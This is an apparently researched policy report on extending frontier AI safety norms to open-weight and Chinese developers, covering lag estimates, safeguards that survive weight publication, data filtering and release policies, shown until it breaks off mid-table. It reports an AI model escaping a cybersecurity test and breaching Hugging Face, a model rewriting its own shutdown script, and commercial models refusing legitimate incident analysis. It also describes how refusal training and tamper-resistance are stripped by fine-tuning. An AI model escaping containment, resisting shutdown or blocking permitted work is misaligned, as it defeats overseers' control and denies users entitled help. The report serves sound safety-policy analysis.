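# Extending Frontier AI Safety Norms to Open-Weight and Foreign Developers

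## Open-weight models, frontier safety norms and the developers outside them

Frontier AI safety norms are the practices that a few large companies share for managing the severe risks of their frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at a given time. The companies test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, restrict what users can do with it, guard it against theft and publish part of what they learn. Most of these practices depend on the developer keeping control of its model, and the laws that now back some of them depend on the developer being within reach of a court. A company that publishes its model for download gives up that control, and a company in another country, especially China, may be out of the court's reach. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves have tried to extend the norms to such developers through release policies, voluntary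 commitments, outside testing, legislation, control over hosting and chips, and agreements between states.

### Weights and their publication

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the training data, so they hold what the model has learned. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, fill about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. They can also change how it behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data.

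The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model only through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer can therefore monitor requests, block customers, fix faults or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and any cloud company can sell access to it. In July 2026 DeepSeek, another Chinese start-up, charged $0.28 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

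People often call such models "open source", which Hall describes as an imprecise shorthand in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Open-source software comes with its source code, so anyone can read it, change it and rebuild the program. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and training code, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many publishers withhold these. In a September 2026 report, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can therefore modify an open-weight model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

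Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 specialised AI chips. But users without this hardware can rent the model from a host, and smaller models improve quickly. In August 2025, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

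Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The developer can delete its own download page, but it cannot find or erase the copies on other people's machines, and those people can pass them on indefinitely. The developer permanently loses the chance to monitor use, fix safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British state body that tests advanced models. A licence can forbid particular uses, but developers have little means of enforcing it. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which Chinese users allegedly put to military use even though Meta's terms prohibited it.

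### What the norms consist of

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the fullest inventory of the norms. It compares the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies and identifies nine common elements. In these frameworks, which are published policies, a developer states which model abilities would require which protections.

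| Practice | Example |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Anthropic sets one at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | OpenAI designs its testing to detect whether a model has reached the company's thresholds. |
| Tests at fixed points | Magic, an American start-up, promises detailed tests for dangerous abilities before it deploys frontier coding models. |
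| Security for the weights | OpenAI requires security controls during development for models that cross its "High" threshold. |
| Safeguards on use | Amazon's developers apply safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. |
| Conditions for withholding a model | OpenAI does not deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. |
| Conditions for stopping development | Meta undertakes to stop work on a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. |
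| Oversight | A safety advisory group at OpenAI reviews and approves the scenarios of harm behind each threshold. |
| Regular revision | Google DeepMind had reached version 3.0 of its framework by late 2025. |

Disclosure and incident reporting have developed alongside these practices. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. In one example of incident reporting, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its experimental models had broken out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and infiltrated Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models.

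METR proposed such policies in 2023, and the first company policy followed in September of that year. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. Parts of the norms have since entered regulation. Both the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for defined risk thresholds. Still, there is less agreement than the word "norm" implies. When METR compared the twelve frameworks, only nine contained thresholds for dangerous abilities, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven dealt with drawing out a model's full ability.

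The twelve included companies from South Korea (Naver), the United Arab Emirates (G42) and Canada (Cohere), so the norms had already spread internationally. They included no Chinese company and not Mistral, the leading French developer, although Mistral and the Chinese start-up Z.ai had both been among the sixteen companies that made the promise at Seoul.

### The developers outside

China has the largest group of developers that publish strong models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a 2025 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a wide range of companies at work there, with substantial government support. DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025 and has since published others, including V4 Pro. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM series.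 Two large internet companies, Alibaba and Tencent, also publish weights. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Tencent released its Hy3 model openly on 6 July 2026, according to *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* in the state-run Global Times. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had championed closed models, began publishing weights in June 2025 under pressure from these competitors.

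American companies publish weights too, though usually of weaker models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, but both kept their best models closed. Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab have also published models. Meta, once the leading American publisher of open weights, offered its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only through an API. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which was then the strongest American open-weight model. The French company Mistral became known for its open-weight models. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed developers' safety practices in July 2025, Mistral had published a scheme for filtering users' inputs but no plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities.

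Open weights and foreign developers pose separate problems for American policymakers, and four companies show how they combine. Anthropic poses neither problem, because it is American and sells access to its Claude models without releasing the weights. Amazon's Ergo is American and open-weight. Amazon is subject to American law and has a safety framework, but no order to the company can now alter the copies of Ergo on other people's machines. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is foreign and closed; Epoch AI lists it as available only through an API. Alibaba can monitor and restrict its use much as Anthropic can with Claude, but Alibaba answers to the Chinese government. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is both foreign and open-weight.

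A measure that addresses foreign developers can fail to address open-weight models, and vice versa. An agreement with Beijing would not affect Ergo, and an American rule on publishing weights would not affect Qwen3-Max. "Open-weight" also describes releases better than companies, since Alibaba and OpenAI each publish the weights of some models and withhold others. Which developers count as foreign depends on the jurisdiction. In the European Union, Mistral is domestic and Anthropic is foreign.

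### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of American developers at 15.8 percent, according to the Stanford researchers. In September 2025, 63 percent of the newly fine-tuned models on the site were built on Chinese models. Long Yue, citing Hugging Face's own figures, reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that the Chinese share of downloads had reached 41 percent by spring 2026.

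Usage has risen even faster on OpenRouter, an American marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese models handled between 6 and 13 percent of its traffic in February 2026, according to a CNBC count cited in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. In the week to 22 November, they processed about 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. In August, 60 percent of the tokens requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren's (2026) article on a congressional report. One case in that report is Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, which built a proprietary model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

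OpenRouter's data leave out everyone who runs a downloaded model privately, so, according to the congressional paper, such data could drastically understate Chinese models' spread. They also leave out the large contracts that companies sign directly with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which could make the Chinese share look too large. Token counts don't measure spending, and closed providers took 96 percent of spending on models at OpenRouter between May and September 2025, before the Chinese surge. Even so, the download and traffic figures establish that safety practices miss a large part of what people run if they exclude developers outside the frontier safety norms.

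### How far open-weight models trail

Three publications from the second half of 2026 estimate the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones: Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026); Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI; and the AISI study.

| Source | Date | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
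| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General benchmarks | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| Barry and Lee | 16 October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

Raschka, an AI researcher, used scores from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Kimi reached that level, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

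The Epoch AI researchers used a similar method with an index of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March (157) and its GPT-5.5 of April (162). They caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

In its own experiments, AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or reverse-engineering software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI then tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer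 of them.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier differ partly because they measure different abilities. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a four-month lag in general ability, shorter than its later estimate for cybersecurity. Estimates also depend on when the lag is measured, because it keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind a month later.

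The choice of tests matters at least as much. Raschka has Meta's Llama 3.1 405B catching up with GPT-4o in July 2024, 71 days after GPT-4o's release. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that used a different mix of tests, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after the release. Public tests also seem to understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. A plausible reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that this had happened with Kimi K3 and guessed that the model was six months behind.

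The cybersecurity figures are more relevant to safety norms, which concern dangerous abilities, and three months is best read as the low end. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figure has shrunk from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

### What the lag means for a norm that only the leaders follow

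Open-weight models lag the leading closed models by three to seven months, so a safeguard on the closed models delays access to dangerous abilities by about that long. Suppose a company finds in April that its new model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and restricts it with filters and vetted access. By autumn another developer may have published the weights of a model with similar abilities, which anyone can use without those restrictions. Something close to this has happened. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

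Opinions differ on whether the delay is worth its drawbacks. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers prevents much, since malicious actors can get comparable models elsewhere. AISI sees the delay as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Stoica's point holds for any ability that an open-weight model already has. It is weaker for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, and the leading developers' tests of closed models also give early warning of dangerous abilities that open-weight models may soon gain.

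The warning can also come earlier than the published lags suggest, because all three estimates count from the day a closed model became available to some or all customers, and companies may have had the ability in private models before that. Large advances may also take longer to copy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in April 2026, and half a year later the best open-weight model still scored five points lower. But AI now advances more in a month than it used to, as Mowshowitz observes, so an unchanged lag leaves defenders with more to prepare for.

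Leading developers that restrict their models also lose business when customers can download an unrestricted one. After OpenAI's experimental model had infiltrated Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. The investigators completed the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model.

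## Which safety measures still work once weights are public

Hugging Face's investigators could use the Chinese model freely because they ran it on their own machines, where no company could refuse their requests. Anyone who downloads a model has the same freedom. Safety measures that run on the developer's servers do not affect a downloaded copy. A few measures are built into the weights, so every copy includes them, but anyone who has a copy can change it.

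Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out sixteen unsolved research problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open release. The two reviews largely agree on which measures still work once weights are public, and the table combines their findings.

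| Measure | What it depends on | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Users needing an account with the developer | Fail for downloaded copies; a host can still ban its own customers |
| Usage monitoring | Requests passing through the developer's servers | Fails for downloaded copies; a host can still monitor its own traffic |
| Input and output filters | The operator choosing to run them | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
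| Security patches | The developer controlling every running copy | Work only where users choose to install them |
| Refusal training | The trained behaviour staying in the weights | Lasts in unmodified copies; further training can remove it |
| Filtering of training data | The model never having learned the dangerous material | The most durable measure so far; does not stop a model using information that a user supplies |
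| Tamper-resistant training | Removal costing more than an attacker will spend | Raises the cost somewhat; outside testers have repeatedly broken it |
| Watermarks | The mark surviving changes to the model | Common modifications can erase them |
| Licence terms | The publisher finding violators and acting against them | Hard to enforce; modified copies do not reliably carry them over |

### Measures that need the developer's control

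In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. If a similar fault appeared in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it. Tse and colleagues add that many applications build on a small number of published models, so one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

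Account bans and monitoring fail for a similar reason, except where users rent the model from a host. The host can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and ban the people responsible, but they can then try another host.

Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that screen requests and answers. Several publishers supply them with their models, including Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and Nvidia (NemoGuard). Anyone running the model can easily leave the filter out. Tse and colleagues still see some value in publishing one, since it prevents accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated users and gives honest businesses something to build on. A bank that runs Qwen for its customers, for example, has its own reasons to use one.

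Watermarks and licences help people respond to misuse after it happens. A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies a model or the text it produces, so investigators can trace misuse to its source. Some watermarks are added by the software that generates the text, and users can switch them off. Others are embedded in the weights, but according to Casper and colleagues they can become undetectable after users make routine, legitimate changes to the model. Researchers can also infer a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of other models, though doing this for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Without reliable tracing, licences are even harder to enforce. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on use often get lost when someone modifies a model and uploads the result, so later users may never see the original terms.

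### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The behaviour is part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model and runs it unchanged gets the refusals too. But the training mostly suppresses harmful abilities rather than erasing them, so a modest amount of further training can bring them back.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their guardrails deliberately removed, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. Customising a model on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken its refusals, so a company that adapts an open-weight model for its own business may make it less safe without knowing.

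A model's size gives some protection. Modifying the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But they note that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and then nobody else needs the expertise. Users of the modified version would still need the hardware to run it, or a host willing to run it for them.

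Tse and colleagues cite research that found that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models grow. When a larger model passes a test by refusing to answer, the result therefore reveals less about what a modified copy could do, which is the case for testing models without their safeguards.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by removing documents about it before training starts. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning rather than recover it with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, is the main study of this method.

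The researchers trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, but differed in what had been removed from their training data. The researchers wanted to remove biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The first step, which needed little computing, checked every document against a list of technical terms. About 92 percent of documents passed because they contained fewer than two of the terms. For the rest, the researchers could add a second step, in which a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts classified each document by whether it was about the dangerous subject. This second step used 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model.

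In the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every document the word list caught, 8.4 percent of the total. In the shorter final phase, they compared two approaches. The strict one used only the word list and removed 9.4 percent of documents, while the milder one used both steps and removed 5 percent. Many harmless biology texts were lost because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

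The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a proxy for weapons knowledge without containing anything dangerous. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, when guessing among four options should score 25, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored the models in a harder format, in which a model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

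The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. Further training on unrelated, harmless text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly disabled the safeguard used for comparison.

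These results are strong, but they have three limitations. First, the models were small. Their 6.9 billion weights fill about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, and Kimi K3's files are more than a hundred times that size. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, would need much heavier filtering. Second, the questions tested factual knowledge, but making a weapon also takes practical skill. Third, the longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which many hobbyists could afford to rent. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a state laboratory could do, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether resistance at this level is a meaningful barrier. Finding suitable training material may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing.

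Results from other work are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite another study in which filtering substantially reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, and tests by OpenAI researchers in which one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. The reason is unclear because developers rarely publish how much they removed or how. So far filtering seems to work for entire fields of science or engineering, but it has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. In July 2026, Anthropic published a newer idea, which is to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model during training so that the developer can withhold those parts when releasing the rest. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

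### Where filtering stops working

A model can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. In practice, a user could paste in a paper or connect the model to a search engine.

The researchers see this as a limited danger, because a person with the same search engine could find the information without the model's help. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model has to find, compare and combine many papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may also do worse with a search engine than one that has it. They know of no direct test of this in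 large models.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove from a model in cybersecurity than in biology. Knowledge of biological weapons is fairly separate from other subjects, so a model can lose it and still be useful to nearly everyone. A security flaw is a mistake in a program, and the understanding that lets a model find and fix the mistake also helps it exploit one. Removing everything useful to an attacker would therefore probably make the model worse at programming. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and no study they cite has settled it. Z.ai titled its August 2026 announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests that the hacking ability was a by-product of the coding ability.

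The most durable safeguard has therefore proved itself in biology, while the open-weight models' best-documented dangerous ability is in cybersecurity.

### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training tries to give a finished model safeguards that are impractical to remove. Unlearning methods aim to delete particular knowledge. Other methods expose the model to simulated attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal processing whenever dangerous material comes up. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so the realistic aim is to make removing them too much trouble.

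Existing defences do poorly by that standard. Their developers often report that they survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when other researchers try to break them, even the best fail after several hundred steps of training, and the leading unlearning methods have repeatedly failed within dozens. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to obscure knowledge that is still in the model. The methods that hold out longer usually also reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

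The difference between inventors' and outsiders' tests is also a reason for caution about *Deep Ignorance*. The team that built the filter reported its 10,000-step result, while the several hundred steps are the best independent result Casper and colleagues know of. There is better reason to expect filtering to last, but outside teams still need to attack it as hard as they have attacked the other methods.

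Combining defences helps to some extent. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, models with both filtered data and circuit breaking resisted some attacks better than models with either one alone. They also refused to use dangerous information that the researchers supplied, which models with only filtered data did not. However, no combination held when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the information. The researchers also tried training the models on deliberately false biology, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

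Few developers report using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten popular open-weight models from 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. Six described some selection of training data for safety, ranging from a few sentences for Alibaba's Qwen3 to a full section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some of these descriptions covered later training rather than the initial data, where filtering probably matters most. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after deliberate tampering. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 covered none of the safeguards in the survey. Companies may do more than they report, and the survey is more than a year old. But developers have weak incentives to adopt robust safeguards, because these are expensive to develop and even good ones can only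 delay a determined attacker.

Two other lines of research would change what publishing a model involves. The first would encrypt a model or tie it to particular chips, so that it runs only with the developer's permission. Such a model would not be open-weight in the ordinary sense, and current encryption methods work only for models far smaller than those at the frontier. The second would let a developer prove mathematically how it trained a model, for example that it left out a certain kind of data. This would be especially useful with foreign developers, because a regulator could check a promise to filter training data without seeing the data itself. For now, producing such a proof for a large model takes too much computing to be practical.

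### Attackers' use of DeepSeek

On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The group used ARTEX, a freely available attack tool that prompts a language model and runs the commands it produces. The group mostly used DeepSeek as the model. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens.

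CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*, but that count includes intrusions in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike also said the agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a human attacker at a keyboard.

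The campaign shows that a Chinese model can do most of the work in a large espionage operation, at least with a person in charge. It does not show that publishing the weights made the attack possible, because press accounts leave open whether the group ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights or paid for DeepSeek's own service. If the group used the service, DeepSeek could have monitored the traffic and closed the account, and the failure would lie in how a foreign company supervises its customers.

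It is also unclear whether the attackers had to remove any safeguards. Researchers at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 say that Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap and its guardrails are already weak, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. As of August 2026, they had not seen an attack using the more powerful Kimi K3, which they think is too expensive for hackers to run.

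It is also unclear from this case how much DeepSeek added to what the group could have done with other models (the marginal risk). Vapor Panda used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, and ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Earlier in October, CrowdStrike described a separate campaign in which a hacker stole data from South Korean financial firms. That hacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash but also used GLM-5.3 and two closed American models, Grok 4.6 and Claude, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. The safeguards on the closed models evidently did not fully block this hacker.

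An earlier case suggests how much the human operator matters. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese hacker who had let a DeepSeek-based agent choose and attack targets on its own. All of the agent's attempts failed, but the hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026).

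ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies and a commercial edition are still circulating, just as copies of a published model keep circulating after its developer withdraws it.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The best-documented defensive use comes from Hugging Face's own account of the July 2026 intrusion. The attacker had left a log of more than 17,000 actions, which the company wanted AI agents to analyze. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI analysis with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took hours instead of the usual days, and that the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems.

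Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack, not to stop it, after its monitoring had already detected it. The model was not necessarily better at this than the American models. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) attributes its advantage to control, not performance. Open weights also played no known part in the attack by OpenAI's models, whose refusals the company had deliberately reduced for the test.

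The case supports two arguments for open weights, one about blocked requests and a stronger one about privacy. A commercial provider could stop blocking legitimate requests by giving vetted security teams less restricted access, but it would find it harder to match the privacy of a model that runs entirely on the defender's machines. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, says explicitly that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises other defenders to choose and vet, before an attack, a capable model that they can run themselves. They can do this only if some developer publishes a good enough model.

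## How a developer decides whether to publish weights

When DeepSeek published V3.2 in December 2025, its documentation did not mention any tests for dangerous abilities, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that week. In July 2026 the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that DeepSeek would open even its strongest models, according to aif.ru's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai issued their framework as advice to any developer deciding whether to publish weights. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to hold weights back. Under both the framework and the policy, the developer compares a new model with the models that people can already use.

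### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek distributes V4 through an API and as weights under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. Under the new policy, the hosted service and the weights need separate approvals, so DeepSeek may approve a model for its own servers without publishing the weights (Exame, 2026).

The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation (such as mass persuasion and deception), and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself autonomously. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models available through an API, then assigns a level from L1 to L3. The table combines *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) with coverage on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

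| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, guardrail-free testing, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin, guardrail-free testing, and approval by the ethics committee |

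DeepSeek rates each area separately because a model with a mediocre average can still be among the best at one dangerous task. A model that reaches L3 in any area has to meet the L3 conditions.

Guardrail-free testing means testing a model without the filters the developer's own service uses. Downloaded copies lack these filters, which can make a large difference to the model's behavior. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* describes testing without the filters, but it does not mention retraining the model to remove its refusals, as an attacker would.

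A red line is a level of risk at which DeepSeek would not release a model. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after all protective measures. DeepSeek puts no number on either. Its red lines are based mainly on the judgement of safety experts and on an international discussion that has barely begun, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Its future model cards, the fact sheets that accompany a release, will state which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish. The company must document the margin internally but has not promised to publish the full analysis, so outsiders will not be able to check the margin.

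According to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, who may include outside experts, and the company will review the whole policy at least once a year. The teams that test a model must be independent of those that manage its release. These rules should make a rushed launch less likely, though the committee still belongs to the company whose releases it judges.

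If DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient margin, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. Alibaba and Tencent have already released advanced models with reduced abilities for cyberattack. DeepSeek could also keep the weights and sell access through its API. Customers who wanted its best model would then depend on its servers, so withholding the weights could help its business as well as safety. Without a published analysis, customers will find it hard to tell whether safety or business drove the decision. DeepSeek has not yet named any model that it would withhold.

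### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues build on a general risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek refers to the same framework for its red-line categories. Many of the framework's protections depend on the developer controlling access to the model, and Tse and colleagues work out what to change when the developer lacks that control. They judge a release on four dimensions.

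The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model. A company that hosts a model can apply the same rules to every customer. Once the weights are public, people may use the model in a hospital, a bank or a hobby project, under different laws and levels of supervision.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including accidents and the model's own behaviour. The framework distinguishes four groups of people, all of whom gain access at once when weights are published: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers who can adjust a model on one machine, professional teams who can retrain it fully, and actors with about as much expertise and computing power as the model's developer.

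Enabling capability is what the model can do without its safeguards. A developer can assess a closed model as customers will use it, but for an open-weight model it has to assess the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights through further training. Tse and colleagues focus especially on bottleneck abilities, those without which a harmful plan would fail.

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Secure networks contribute to it, as do DNA suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. Open weights can also contribute, because defenders can run and adapt the model themselves. A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together create more risk than society can absorb. Whether the same model is acceptable could therefore depend on how strong the defences are.

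This reasoning leads to lower thresholds for open weights. A model that could help someone attack a power grid may be tolerable behind an API, where filters and account bans stop some attempts, but too dangerous as a download. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be. They also admit that the contrast with closed models is less clear in practice, since customers can sometimes use the developer's fine-tuning service to override a closed model's safeguards. They add that developers might later be able to raise the threshold if outside researchers prove good at spotting threats in open models.

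After the assessment, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone modifies the model maliciously | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protection | Restrict or stage the release, for example through vetted researchers, approved downloads or an API |
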